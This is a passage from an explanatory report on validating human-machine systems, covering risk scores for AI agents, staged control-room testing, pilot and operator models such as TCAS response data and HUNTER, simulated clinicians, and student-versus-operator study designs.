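The value of A ranges from 1, for an agent that only retrieves information, to 10, for one that changes its own behaviour over time. The multipliers are larger when actions are hard to undo, hard to explain or likely to affect patients. An agent that compares designs for a clinical trial scores 9 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 30.4, a "very high" risk, even though a person must approve the final design. Agents with higher scores require more testing, documentation and monitoring.

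The tests then have to show that the reviewer can prevent harm. A reviewer needs enough information to notice an error, the authority to stop the agent, and time to do so. Suppose an agent ranks hospitals for a trial but loses the data on their current capacity when one program passes its results to another. The final ranking may look reasonable, and a reviewer who sees only the ranking can't spot the omission. A reviewer who checks the data only at the start will miss an error that the agent makes later. Testers could remove the capacity data and count how many reviewers notice.

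Burugupalli and colleagues have applied the framework to four uses, two of them based on real systems at the drug company AstraZeneca. This shows that people can use it to work out which tests an agent needs, but not that those tests catch more failures than existing methods do. The multipliers are illustrative, and when the team tried a smaller set, three of the four uses dropped to a lower risk category. The team plans a 12- to 18-month evaluation of three to five systems at two or more organisations. It may measure how often independent assessors agree on the risk and how many preselected failures the tests detect.

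### Cost, weak early evidence and the final decision

A series of tests needs more planning, participants and simulator time than a single test. Supporters expect to make up for this by finding faults while they are still easy to fix and by shortening the final test. That is plausible, but the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency acknowledges that the savings have yet to be demonstrated, and it expects adoption to depend largely on avoiding a substantial increase in resources. A full series would be hard to justify for a small change to a familiar display. The Agency advises starting early with parts that are new, complex or critical to safety and doing less early validation of familiar designs, which is a reasonable way to limit the extra work.

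Early tests can provide evidence that is good enough for a limited decision, although critics can also object that this evidence is weak because so much will change. The Agency agrees that concept validation is "more predictive and uncertain than demonstrative and definitive". It removed two earlier stages, planning and requirements, from its example after reviewers doubted that tests at that point would be worth the effort. NASA's first study of small drones, for example, assumed a drone that could turn instantly. The study was still a sound basis for choosing between two zones, but it would have been a poor basis for letting that drone fly among other aircraft.

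The hardest problem is who makes the final decision. After a single test, an independent team reports whether the control room met its criteria, and the regulator can accept or reject that finding. In a series of tests, several teams, some more independent than others, each contribute part of the finding. Using a fully independent team for every stage would be a heavy burden, so the Agency expects some teams to include designers, and admits that this may weaken confidence in the conclusions. It recommends documenting every test, the reasons for it and the remaining uncertainties, but does not say how much evidence is enough.

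The drone tests show that people still have to make judgments even when the records are good. The measurements supported a radar range of 2.5 nautical miles, but the pilots wanted at least 3, and someone had to decide how much the pilots' doubts should count against 42 encounters without a loss. The alarm-advice tool's owner and regulator should agree before the first stage who will make such decisions and which results would be enough to keep the tool out of the control room.

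## Can a model of the operator replace the operator?

Fast-time simulation requires a program to stand in for the operator. Supporters of simulation accept this because no crew could fly 500,000 encounters. Supporters of whole-system testing object that a program can't reveal how people misunderstand a machine unless someone has already written the misunderstanding into it. Each side is right about some uses of the model. A crude operator model can be good enough for finding hard scenarios for crews to try, and sometimes for choosing between two designs. Estimating how often the person and the machine will fail together requires much better evidence about people.

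### Four kinds of operator model

| Kind of model | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed response | The machine's instruction | The same action after the same delay every time |
| Response probability | The instruction and features of the situation | The chance that the person acts on it |
| Cognitive model | Tasks, equipment, and limits on attention and memory | Task times and workload |
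| Procedure-following virtual operator | Written procedures and a plant simulator | Actions, errors and task times |

The TCAS simulations represent the standard pilot as a fixed response defined by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). This simulated pilot waits five seconds after the first advisory and 2.5 seconds after any later one, and accelerates harder, at 0.35 g, if TCAS reverses or strengthens its advice.

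Adding a response probability to the model allows for a pilot who does nothing. In the simplest version, every pilot follows, say, 90% of advisories. A better version calculates the probability for each encounter from records of what pilots did in similar ones.

Cognitive models are meant to reproduce the causes of behaviour. In *Human Performance Modeling*, Gore and Corker describe Air MIDAS, which NASA and San José State University developed for aviation. Information about the simulated aircraft and its surroundings passes through models of vision, hearing and attention into a working memory. A scheduler then checks whether the simulated person has the capacity to start a task, and can postpone or suspend it if not. A simulated pilot busy with a radio call may therefore respond late to a warning, even though nobody programmed that delay.

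HUNTER, a virtual operator for nuclear plants, works through a plant's written procedures in a simulator. In *Virtual Human in the Loop (VHITL)*, Boring, Ulrich and colleagues (2025) divide it into three modules, which hold the procedure steps, simulate the plant, and represent influences on the operator such as stress. A highly stressed virtual operator may work faster or slower than usual and is more likely to skip a step. HUNTER can repeat a scenario thousands of times and record errors, time taken, and estimates of workload and situation awareness.

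### How often pilots follow an advisory

The fixed model's delay is close to the average measured in pilots. In *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* (2023), Sybert Stroeve of the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre cites onboard recordings of 79 advisories from four European airlines. Pilots took about five seconds on average to respond to a first advisory, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 seconds, but they mostly accelerated more gently than the model assumes.

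The model is much less accurate about whether pilots respond at all. Stroeve also cites a EUROCONTROL analysis of 1,176 advisories in European airspace. Eight seconds after the first advisory, 10% of crews had not followed it or had gone the opposite way. For advisories to climb or descend, the figure was 27%. From a survey of 3,800 pilots, EUROCONTROL estimated that crews did not follow about 11% of advisories. The most common reason, given by 45%, was that they could see the other aircraft or were already avoiding it.

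The largest set of records, from the United States, covers 80,955 encounters that radars near large airports recorded between 2008 and 2016. Londner and Moss (2017) used it in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*. The first TCAS advisory in each encounter was to climb or descend, normally at 1,500 feet per minute. Londner and Moss counted a response if the aircraft reached at least 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds. By this generous standard, pilots responded to only 56% of the advisories, or 62% excluding approaches to parallel runways.

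Londner and Moss then looked for features of an encounter that predict a response. They used a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which each variable's probability depends on the variables that point to it. An algorithm chose the connections that best fitted the data without making the network too complicated. Five features turned out to matter directly:

- whether the advisory told the pilot to reverse a climb or descent already under way
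- whether the aircraft were approaching parallel runways
- whether the advisory was to climb or to descend
- how far apart the aircraft were horizontally
- how fast the pilot's aircraft was already climbing or descending.

The first two had the most influence. Away from parallel runways, pilots responded to 47% of advisories that reversed their current movement and about 68% of the others. On parallel approaches, they responded to only 7% of the reversing advisories. Nearly all of these were instructions to climb while the pilot was descending, which would mean abandoning the landing. Often the aircraft that triggered the advisory was one the pilot could see on the next runway.

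### Why an average rate understates the risk

Londner and Moss tested four pilot models in simulations of almost four million encounters. The first model always responded, and the second responded 86% of the time, regardless of the encounter. The third followed 66% of advisories to climb or descend, while the fourth's chance of following them depended on the features of the encounter. Both the third and fourth followed all other advisories.

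The risk ratio rose at each step. Some increase was expected, since pilots who sometimes ignore TCAS have more near mid-air collisions than pilots who never do. The increase from the third version to the fourth is more important, because the two versions used the same average response rate and differed only in which encounters had no pilot response.

Suppose there are two equally common kinds of encounter. In the easy kind, following the advisory reduces the chance of a near mid-air collision from 1% to zero, and 90% of pilots follow it. In the dangerous kind, following it reduces the chance from 10% to zero, but only 40% of pilots do. The average response rate is 65%. An analyst who applies that rate to both kinds gets a remaining risk of

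0.35 × (1% + 10%) / 2 = 1.9%.

With the separate rates, the remaining risk is

(0.10 × 1% + 0.60 × 10%) / 2 = 3.1%.

The average rate therefore hides more than a third of the risk. In general,

average risk removed = average response rate × average benefit of responding + covariance of the two.

An analyst who uses only the average response rate leaves out the covariance between how likely people are to respond and how much a response would help. When people respond least where a response would help most, the covariance is negative and the omission makes the system look better than it is. If people responded most readily in the dangerous cases, the omission would make it look worse.

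Londner and Moss found the harmful pattern in their simulations, where responding helped more in the encounters for which the average overestimated the pilots' response. The alarm-advice tool could easily have the same problem. Operators might accept its advice nine times in ten overall but resist it when it contradicts an action they have already started, which is when they most need correcting.

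The radar data may not show how pilots respond to dangerous encounters, because most of the recorded encounters were safe. An earlier analysis that Londner and Moss cite found that 51% of US advisories came when the aircraft were already safely separated by 500 feet of altitude. Many of the pilots who did nothing were probably right. Some of them might respond promptly to a real threat, in which case the fourth version overstates the risk. Brunswik's complaint about unrepresentative situations therefore applies even to these 80,955 real encounters. The radar data also leave out air traffic controllers' instructions and the earlier traffic alerts, either of which could affect what a pilot does.

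### How much the pilot model changes the result

Stroeve studied the same problem but kept the encounters fixed and changed the pilots. He compared TCAS with a development version of ACAS Xa, the ACAS X variant for airliners. For the main comparison, he created four sets of 50,000 encounters that would all end in a near mid-air collision if nobody acted. The aircraft flew straight in one set, turned in another, changed their vertical speed in a third, and did both in the fourth. He ran each encounter 20 times with different random sensor errors.

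The table shows how many near mid-air collisions remained per 10,000 encounters in the simplest and the most complicated sets.

| Simulated pilots | TCAS, straight flight | ACAS Xa, straight flight | TCAS, turns and vertical changes | ACAS Xa, turns and vertical changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both give the standard response | 0.01 | 0 | 39 | 34 |
| Both respond, with varying delay and acceleration | 0.2 | 0 | 46 | 49 |
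| Each follows 90% of first advisories and may change their mind later | 12 | 14 | 76 | 95 |
| Each follows 90% of first advisories and never changes their mind | 111 | 103 | 195 | 211 |
| One gives the standard response, one never responds | 48 | 22 | 333 | 398 |

In the complicated encounters, whether pilots respond matters far more than whether they have TCAS or ACAS Xa. If both pilots give the standard response, replacing TCAS with ACAS Xa prevents about five of the 39 remaining near mid-air collisions. If one pilot stops responding, the number of near mid-air collisions rises from 39 to 333.

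Stroeve also separated the sources of the remaining risk. For TCAS in the complicated encounters, the flight paths alone account for 31 near mid-air collisions per 10,000, and sensor errors add eight. Pilots add 156 if the model assumes they never change their minds, 37 if they may reconsider, and only seven if they always respond but vary their timing. Pilot performance was usually the largest contribution across all the encounter sets, but its size depended heavily on assumptions about what pilots do after ignoring a first advisory. There is less evidence on this than on first responses, although European radar data suggest that pilots follow later advisories more often.

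The figure of 111 for straight flight shows how much a small omission can matter. If each pilot independently ignores TCAS 10% of the time, both respond in 81% of encounters, one ignores it in 18% and both ignore it in 1%. When both ignore it, all 10,000 encounters end in a near mid-air collision. The expected number is therefore

0.81 × 0.01 + 0.18 × 48 + 0.01 × 10,000 ≈ 109,

which is close to the simulated result. Of these 109, 100 come from the 1% of encounters in which neither pilot responds. Validation studies have usually simulated only the cases in which both pilots respond or one does not, and then combined the two results according to the assumed response rate. With a 90% rate, that calculation gives about five. Even 109 may be too low, because two pilots who can see each other may both decide to ignore their advisories, so their decisions would not be independent.

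Pilot behaviour also changes which system does better. In the complicated encounters, ACAS Xa does better with standard pilots, but TCAS does slightly better when the pilots' timing varies and clearly better when they sometimes ignore advice. Stroeve doesn't conclude that TCAS is safer. His encounters give complicated manoeuvres far more weight than real traffic does, and he tested an unfinished version of ACAS Xa without the position broadcasts it can use. Still, the results show that a comparison based only on standard pilots can favour a system that depends more on standard behaviour. Similarly, he suggests that ACAS Xa may be more sensitive to sensor errors because its developers did not include them consistently when they optimised it.

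### Remote pilots who follow advice too literally

The pilot of a large drone has a more complicated job than an airline pilot responding to TCAS. ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for these drones, first shows headings and climb rates to avoid, much like the bands in NASA's studies. If the conflict gets worse, it issues direct instructions, which can include turns as well as climbs or descents.

In *The critical impact of remote pilot modelling in evaluation of detect-and-avoid systems*, Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean (2024) modelled this pilot with 26 adjustable settings, or 40 if the behaviour varies randomly. They simulated 72 encounters between two drones that both had ACAS Xu. When the pilots followed the early guidance, they lost the required separation in 1% to 28% of runs, depending on the delay, the sensor errors, and whether they manoeuvred vertically, horizontally or both.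 For example, without sensor errors, pilots who manoeuvred in both directions lost separation in 2.8% of encounters if they acted without consulting a controller, and in 9.7% if the consultation added ten seconds.

Faster responses did not always help. In one encounter, a climbing drone met a descending one whose course differed by 45 degrees. With the longer delay, the drones passed each other after some wavering. With the shorter delay, each drone repeatedly turned away, headed back towards its route when the guidance allowed it, and met the other again, and this was still happening five minutes after they would originally have met. When the team added random sensor errors, the deadlock broke in seven of ten runs.

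Stroeve and colleagues think real people would be unlikely to keep weaving like this, and a controller might step in. The result therefore poorly predicts what pilots will do, but it exposes a gap in the system, which guides pilots around traffic but not safely back to their route. The gap was easy to see because the model followed the guidance more literally than a person would. An autopilot that followed the guidance automatically might behave much like the model.

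The earlier test they cite, which used human pilots, supports part of this. Some pilots lost separation because they returned to their route too soon. Pilots followed 94% of the first instructions to turn, but fewer than half from the fourth update onwards. A model with one fixed compliance rate would not reproduce that decline.

### Testing a cognitive model and a virtual operator

A cognitive model could be more useful for a new design, because there are no records of people using the design. The model should be able to predict behaviour from what psychologists already know about attention and memory, but its predictions have to be tested against how people behave when they use the same design.

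Gore and Corker compared Air MIDAS with people on one such question. Under a proposal called free flight, aircrews would take over some responsibility for keeping aircraft apart. The model was run 50 times under current rules and 50 times under free flight. In each run, an aircraft on a 20-minute cruise met another on a conflicting path. The model predicted a higher workload under free flight. A separate study of air traffic controllers working a simulated sector of Florida airspace also found a higher workload.

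The agreement is encouraging but weak. The model's workload ratings differed from people's in size and variability, and the two studies used different scales. Gore and Corker did not consider these differences critical because they mainly wanted to test procedures and timing. But a model that predicts only whether workload goes up or down has a 50% chance of being right by luck. The predicted difference was small, but its statistical significance was extremely high because the runs varied so little. People differ in ways the model may leave out, so 50 runs of one model are not equivalent to 50 people.

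HUNTER has an advantage in a control room because written procedures specify much of the operators' work. At Three Mile Island, an operator made a mistake by reading a gauge as his procedure had taught him to. A virtual operator with the same procedure might have made the same mistake, and engineers could have found the problem before the accident. HUNTER would be less useful for predicting what a crew does when no procedure fits or when an experienced operator deliberately departs from one.

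Boring and colleagues report that HUNTER has faithfully reproduced human performance in various normal and abnormal nuclear scenarios, but they give no error rates or task times. They call tests with people the "gold standard" and propose using HUNTER to choose what to test. They acknowledge that the approach may not extend well to work with fewer written rules.

In a strong check, the modellers would state their predictions before anyone sees the crews' results. The International HRA Empirical Study compared predictions from human reliability analysis (methods for estimating the probability of human error) with the performance of crews in the Halden simulator in Norway. A similar comparison for HUNTER should include scenarios that its developers did not use to adjust it, and report task times and kinds of error as well as the overall failure rate. Crews make serious errors so rarely that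 a small study may contain none, and a model that predicted no errors would then match the observed failure rate exactly.

### Simulated clinicians and language models

Developers of AI decision support have a strong incentive to use simulated clinicians, because real ones are expensive and studies with them may need ethical approval. *SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025) describes a simulated psychologist built to test a tool that estimates the severity of depression and post-traumatic stress from recorded interviews. The simulated psychologist can accept the estimate, raise it, lower it or defer the decision. The paper reports 480,000 simulated decisions based on 276 interviews, with different screens, time limits and attitudes to risk.

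Their main result is that asking simulated psychologists to confirm an override raised acceptance of the AI's estimate by 22.9 percentage points. The increase follows largely from a rule written into the simulation. When a simulated psychologist chose to override but the calculated probability of that choice was below a threshold, the program changed the override to an acceptance. This rule can only raise acceptance, and it can't show whether real psychologists would give up when asked for an extra click, click without thinking or reconsider the case.

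Cenacchi and colleagues also report that 95% of decisions took less than about 139 milliseconds. This is evidence that the software responds quickly, but no psychologist could review an interview in that time. Higher acceptance is an improvement only if the extra estimates that psychologists accept are correct.

Cenacchi and colleagues based the rules on published findings about biases and interruptions, but did not compare the simulated decisions with those of psychologists who used the same screens. They acknowledge that the rules are much simpler than real clinical reasoning. They recommend a small pilot with clinicians, after which developers would adjust the rules to match what the clinicians did and rerun the simulation. The plan is sensible if the developers then test the adjusted model on other clinicians. Otherwise, they would only show that it can reproduce the data they fitted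 it to.

A language model could simulate the psychologist in place of these rules. It could read the interview, respond to the wording on the screen and give a reason for its decision, and it might misunderstand the tool in ways that nobody had programmed. A plausible reason doesn't show that a psychologist would make the same choice, so developers would need to compare the model's decisions with those of clinicians on the same cases, including cases in which the tool is wrong. They should also use unpublished results, because published studies may be in the model's training data.

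Boring and colleagues are considering training machine-learning models on both human performance data and the output of HUNTER, which does not use a language model. Training on HUNTER's output could produce a faster or more flexible virtual operator, but it would also pass on HUNTER's assumptions, so agreement between the two models would be weak evidence that either one behaves like a person.

### What evidence each use needs

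Using a model to find scenarios for human tests requires the least evidence. The model only has to identify situations in which people might have trouble, and a wrong pick wastes one crew trial. A missed scenario is more serious, because it may never reach a crew. If the alarm-advice tool's owner has 20 trials, it could use 15 for scenarios in which a virtual operator performed poorly and five for scenarios picked at random from the rest. If crews struggle just as often in the random five, the model is not helping. Twenty trials can reveal only a large failure of this kind, so the owner should keep the results and add to them with each new test.

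Ranking designs is more demanding, and the evidence required depends on how the designs differ. If people would respond to two designs in the same way, engineers can vary the operator model and see whether the ranking changes. It did not change for TCAS versions 7.0 and 7.1, because 7.1 was safer at every assumed response rate. The ranking of TCAS and ACAS Xa did change in Stroeve's complicated encounters, so choosing between them for that kind of traffic would require better data on pilots.

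The choice can also depend on whether people respond differently to the two designs. Londner and Moss give the example of a collision avoidance system that can tell a pilot to climb or descend. Descending may be safer if the pilot obeys, but climbing may be safer overall if the pilot is more likely to do it. Similarly, two versions of the alarm-advice tool may give the same advice in different words, and a model with a fixed acceptance rate would rank them equal. Engineers would need to test both versions with people, or use a model that has correctly predicted such differences before. Random guessing between two designs would produce five correct predictions out of five about 3% of the time.

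To estimate absolute risk, an analyst needs response rates from situations like the ones that cause accidents, with enough detail to show how those rates change with the situation. The analyst also needs evidence about what people do after rejecting the first piece of advice, and whether two people tend to make the same mistake. Aviation has some of this information, but published estimates of how often pilots fail to follow an advisory still range from about 10% to more than 40%, partly because researchers define a response differently and count different advisories. The analyst should carry that range through to the final estimate.

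The owner of a new alarm-advice tool would have no such records. A cognitive model or a virtual operator could estimate how often operators will follow wrong advice. Until someone has compared that estimate with how trained crews behave, the owner should treat it as an assumption and report how the estimated risk changes if the assumption is wrong.

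## Do study participants work as operators do? Expertise and procedures

Plants can rarely spare licensed operators for research, and full-scope simulators are expensive to run, so many researchers study students doing a simplified task. Researchers can learn useful things about a design this way, but students lack professional operators' experience, and a simplified task may leave out the crew, procedures and habits that shape real work. How much this matters depends on the claim the study has to support.

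Cheap studies have several advantages. Researchers can give every participant the same fault at the same moment, change one feature of a display at a time, and repeat the experiment elsewhere. They can also run more trials: one experiment with 20 students and 20 operators had 240 trials, while the validation of Olkiluoto 3 had 12. For a new type of reactor, there may be no experienced operators to recruit. *Studying Control Room Operations on a Shoestring Budget* makes this case for Rancor, a simplified reactor simulator that companies now use to develop control rooms for advanced reactors. It presents Rancor as a complement to full-scope studies with licensed operators.

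The argument against using students as participants is that experts do the job differently. An experienced operator knows which readings matter in each situation, has a routine for checking them, and may know that one of the plant's level sensors tends to stick. A student would depend on the alarm-advice tool for all of this. The tool could therefore look very helpful in a student study but add little in the plant.

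### Students and operators on the same simulator

Rancor simulates a simplified pressurised water reactor on a single screen, which one person operates with a mouse while following short paper procedures. In *Human Unimodel for Nuclear Technology to Enhance Reliability (HUNTER) Demonstration* (2022), Park, Boring and colleagues compared 20 professionals from Korean nuclear plants with 20 nuclear engineering students from Chosun University, partly to supply data for the virtual operator HUNTER. All but one of the professionals held a current licence, and the exception had 14 years' experience. The students received about three hours of training and the professionals about two.

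Each participant worked through six scenarios drawn at random from ten. Three were normal operations, such as start-up or shutdown, and three involved faults, such as a failed pump or a ruptured steam generator tube with a faulty indicator. Any departure from the written procedure counted as an error.

| Measure | Operators | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per 1,000 tasks | 6 | 9 |
| Workload rating (higher means harder) | 3.12 | 4.15 |
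| Self-rated situation awareness (higher is better) | 20.2 | 18.2 |
| Seconds per task, normal scenarios | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| Seconds per task, fault scenarios | 3.4 | 4.7 |

The operators made fewer errors than the students, though the difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.046). Averaged over all scenarios, the two groups did not differ significantly in seconds per task. However, operators were slower than students in normal operation and faster when something had failed, so a researcher who timed only normal start-ups would have concluded that students work faster.

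The students' errors also rose with their workload (a correlation of 0.49), while the operators' errors were not significantly correlated with theirs (0.17). Park and colleagues infer that the task put the students under pressure but was comfortable for the operators. If so, a display that reduces workload might prevent errors among students but not among operators.

Eye-tracking showed that during normal operation, operators concentrated on the core temperature, while students also looked at the rod position and the power controls. Park and colleagues suggest that the students were still looking for the right controls. If so, a layout that makes controls easier to find would help students more than operators.

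### From a simple simulator to a full one

The Compact Nuclear Simulator, built by the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, has a more complicated plant model and screens than Rancor, but is still simplified. In *Comparison of Error Rate Depending on Operator Expertise and Simulator Complexity*, Yang, Park and colleagues (2023) analysed errors made by 36 operators and 36 students on the two simulators.

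| Simulator | Operators' errors per 1,000 tasks | Students' errors per 1,000 tasks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rancor | 5.9 | 9.5 | 1.6 |
| Compact Nuclear Simulator | 5.1 | 16.8 | 3.3 |

The operators' advantage was therefore roughly twice as large on the harder simulator. A correction factor calculated on Rancor would have been badly wrong on the Compact Nuclear Simulator. The scenarios also differed, with ten on Rancor and four on the other simulator, so some of the increase may come from the scenarios rather than the complexity of the screens.

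Neither study put students in a full-scope control room, so the size of the gap there is unknown. *A Comparison of Human Error Probabilities Collected from HuREX and SHEEP Frameworks* (Park, Boring and Kim, 2021) does, however, compare error rates on Rancor with those of licensed operators on full-scope simulators, using 223 records from HuREX, a Korean database of such errors. Only three kinds of error had a rate for all three groups.

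| Error | Operators, full-scope simulator | Operators, Rancor | Students, Rancor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out a procedure step | 5.6% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Leaving out a discrete control action, such as starting a pump | 1.5% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Getting a dynamic control action wrong, such as adjusting a valve as the plant responds | 0.7% | 35% | 50% |

For both discrete and dynamic control actions, error rates depended far more on the simulator than on whether the participants were students or operators. Operators on Rancor left out discrete actions about a tenth as often as operators on full-scope simulators, but got dynamic actions wrong about 50 times as often. Students' error rates were much closer to those of operators on Rancor than either group's were to the full-scope rates. Rancor is a small simulator that offers fewer chances to forget something, which probably explains the low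 rate of omissions. The high error rate for dynamic actions is harder to explain, and the comparison does not include the number of attempts behind each percentage.

Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory hope eventually to infer full-scope error rates from student data. These results suggest that they will need a separate correction for each kind of task, because Rancor's rates are far too low for some errors and far too high for others. Students made more errors overall, but operators left out procedure steps more than four times as often.

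A study without operators for comparison can't separate these influences. *InSight-R* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested a method for finding the parts of a digital control room that are likely to cause errors. Six graduate students in nuclear science looked up plant readings on a simulator, in sessions of 20 to 40 minutes. A reward for the fastest participant was meant to create stress and encourage errors. The students ticked off each step on a verification card and left out none, but they made errors on 12 of the routes through the screens.

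Some of those 12 routes may well be confusing. But an error could also have come from inexperience or from hurrying to win the reward, and an operator who puts accuracy before speed might not make it. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that students may make errors that operators would not, but argue that this doesn't limit the method's use in real plants because the list of risky steps can change as new data arrive. That is a fair defence of the method, but the current list still shows only where six hurried students went wrong. It would be useful for choosing which screens to test with operators.

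### How procedures enter a test

Professionals also work within procedures, and a study has to reproduce enough of these for their experience to be useful. Written steps are the easiest part to reproduce, though even they take more work than one might expect. *Designing Realistic, Full-Mission, Human-in-the-Loop Aviation Simulation Studies* (Burian, Pruchnicki and Christopher, 2011) describes lessons from preparing a NASA study in which pilots had to do everything they would do on a real flight.

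To create the weather, the team sketched pressure systems and fronts on a map of the route, worked out the resulting winds, and set conditions for each reporting station. They then obtained a real weather briefing for the route and replaced its contents with their invented weather, so that pilots and controllers received a document that looked real and matched the simulator. Recorded airport information gets a new identifying letter at least once an hour, so the letter also had to change during the flight. A pilot who noticed an outdated letter or an impossible wind might stop treating the flight as real.

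The real procedures also kept changing. A few weeks before the first trials, the authorities substantially altered a departure procedure that the study used. The team adopted the new version and redid part of its task analysis, and the change altered the pilots' workload. Burian and colleagues advise researchers to set a date after which they stop updating charts and databases, because a study can't have some participants fly the old procedure and others the new one. They also recommend trying out the scenario in the simulator several times during its design. A revision to the pump-trip procedure could likewise change the operators' workload even if the alarm-advice tool stayed the same.

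Crew roles are harder to reproduce than documents. In a control room, a supervisor may read out a step, an operator repeats it and carries it out, and a colleague checks the result. Each of them can catch errors. Rancor allows only one participant at a time, so its error rates don't reflect the chance that a second person would catch an error or that the two would misunderstand each other.

Whether a crew follows the tool's advice can depend on who has the authority to change procedures. Suppose the tool recommends the procedure for a leak while the supervisor is already working through the one for a pump trip. The turbine operator sees the advice first but can't change procedures, so he or she must interrupt the supervisor to mention it. A student working alone would just switch. A study with students would therefore measure how convincing the advice is but not whether a junior operator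 would speak up, which also affects the result in the plant.

Handovers create a similar problem. If the night crew learns that a level sensor is unreliable but forgets to mention it at handover, the day crew may accept a diagnosis that the night crew would have rejected. Most simulator trials start with a fresh crew and a plant that has no recent history. Testers could instead start with a handover briefing and a shift log that both omit the sensor problem.

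*Managing the Complexity of Collaborative Simulation-Based Human-in-the-Loop Experimentation* (Prochnow and Portigue, 2021) gives advice on running such group studies, based on more than 60 experiments at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government. The participants in one experiment may come from several organisations, each with its own procedures and chain of command. Prochnow and Portigue recommend recruiting the people who will use the system and training them until they are proficient. Each role should stay with the same person throughout, because the effect of a change of person could be mistaken for an effect of the new system. Participants should also know that the experiment is testing the system, not them, because people who think someone is grading them may avoid risks.

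Prochnow and Portigue also want open-minded participants who are not attached to old technologies. This makes sense for exploring a new idea, but it is a poor rule for validation because a plant's staff will include people who like the old alarm panel and distrust the new tool. Their reluctance is part of what the test needs to measure. The nuclear rule that crews should vary as the plant's staff do is better for validation.

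### Work as written and work as done

Even a perfect copy of the procedures would describe only what people are instructed to do (work as prescribed), not what they actually do (work as done), which includes shortcuts, extra checks and sensible departures from the instructions. The two can differ a good deal, as when pilots landing on parallel runways disregard a TCAS advisory about an aircraft they can see.

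During an automatic start-up on Rancor, for example, two students and one operator moved on to the next step before the reactor had reached the 20% level that the current step required. Park and colleagues classify such cases as rule violations in their comparison of the Rancor data with full-scope records. Rule violations made up most of the wrong actions (as opposed to omissions) on Rancor. On the full-scope simulators, omissions were more common than wrong actions.

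Park and colleagues think simplified simulators may encourage violations, though they say only further experiments could confirm this. People may move on early on Rancor because nothing serious happens if they do and no supervisor is there to object. The operator may also have judged that the level would reach 20% soon enough. An error count doesn't distinguish a careless skip from a considered one, so it can't show whether the operator and the two students made the same kind of skip.

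This affects any comparison between students and operators. If testers count every departure from the procedure as an error, an expert who skips a pointless check scores worse than a beginner who performs it without understanding why. Testers can reduce the problem by also recording whether the plant stayed within its limits and by asking participants afterwards why they departed from the procedure. For the alarm-advice tool, they should also find out how crews handle alarms now. If experienced operators already ignore half the steps in the alarm procedure, a tool that speeds up those steps will save less time than it would if operators followed them all.

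### Experts at the job, beginners with the tool

Even professional operators recruited for a study have no experience with a new tool. Those in the Rancor experiment had worked in real control rooms for years but had only about two hours' training on Rancor. They had not learned how its reactor responded to the mouse, which may be one reason why they got dynamic control wrong so often.

Nuclear validation teams deal with this by training crews until their performance is roughly stable. That works for skills such as finding the right screen, but trust can take much longer to settle. If the alarm-advice tool is wrong once in a hundred episodes, an operator who practises on 20 randomly chosen episodes has about an 82% chance of starting the test without having seen it make a mistake, even if their response times are already steady.

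Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define effects that separate these stages. They found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice had addressed how people's behaviour changes as they use it. Suppose testers measure how often operators choose the correct procedure in their fiftieth alarm episode. Operators who have never had the tool succeed 80% of the time. The rate is 76% for those who first receive it in that episode, because it distracts them, 88% for those who have had it all along, and 74% for those who had it for 49 episodes and then lost it.

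| Effect | Comparison | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| First-use effect | First use, against never having had the tool | 76 − 80 = −4 points |
| Learning effect | Having had it all along, against first use | 88 − 76 = +12 points |
| Total effect | Having had it all along, against never | 88 − 80 = +8 points |
| Effect on unaided skill | Having just lost it, against never | 74 − 80 = −6 points |

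Wang and Baiocchi call these the immediate, habituation, global and skilling effects. The total is always the sum of the first-use and learning effects, so reporting only the total can hide two large changes in opposite directions. In the example, a short test would lead evaluators to reject a tool that helps people once they are used to it. The remedy would be more practice before operators rely on it, or a clearer display. If the signs were reversed, a short test would lead evaluators to approve a tool whose benefit later fades because operators start to accept all its recommendations or ignore it.

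The settled effect is the total effect once further use no longer changes it. A plant's owner needs to know this effect most. Wang and Baiocchi do not try to estimate effects over the very long run, because that would require strong assumptions or extremely large datasets. A test after 50 episodes therefore measures the effect only at that point, and the owner has to check in service whether it lasts.

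Two common trial designs can't separate the stages. In the first, each person either always or never has the tool. This measures the total effect efficiently but doesn't show how much of it comes from learning. In the second, each case is randomly assigned to be handled with or without the advice. Everyone gets only part of the normal exposure, which can also distort the measured total effect.

Suppose continuous use makes people 20 percentage points more likely to agree with a tool that is right 90% of the time. If they are choosing between two options, the extra agreement raises their accuracy by 0.20 × (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.16, or 16 percentage points. If people see the advice in only half of cases, they develop about half of this extra agreement, so a long trial would understate the benefit by about eight points. If people instead learn to ignore a generally good tool because of its occasional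 mistakes, the same trial would overstate the benefit.

Wang and Baiocchi recommend a "stepped double wedge" design. Some people always have the tool and some never do. Others start without it and receive it at different times, and the rest start with it and lose it at different times. At each point in the trial, testers can compare new users, experienced users, people who have just lost the tool and people who have never had it.

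The new design needs many participants. In one set of simulations, people came to agree with the tool more as they used it. When this change was strong, the design needed at least about 175 participants to estimate the average total effect more accurately than case-by-case assignment. When the change was weaker, it needed more than 800. The Finnish unit whose operators answered the questionnaire about their control room had 30 operators. The method also assumes that participants don't influence one another, but operators work in crews and talk about new equipment. Wang and Baiocchi suggest assigning whole groups or sites in such cases, but there are even fewer of those to compare.

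A plant could use a coarser version. Half the crews would train with the alarm-advice tool for three months and half without it. Testers would then test some crews from each half with the tool and some without it, which covers all four conditions at one point in time. With six crews, each condition would have only one or two, so several plants would need to pool their results to detect anything but a very large effect. If the supplier changed the tool during those months, the results would mix two versions of the tool.

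### Which difference could reverse the conclusion?

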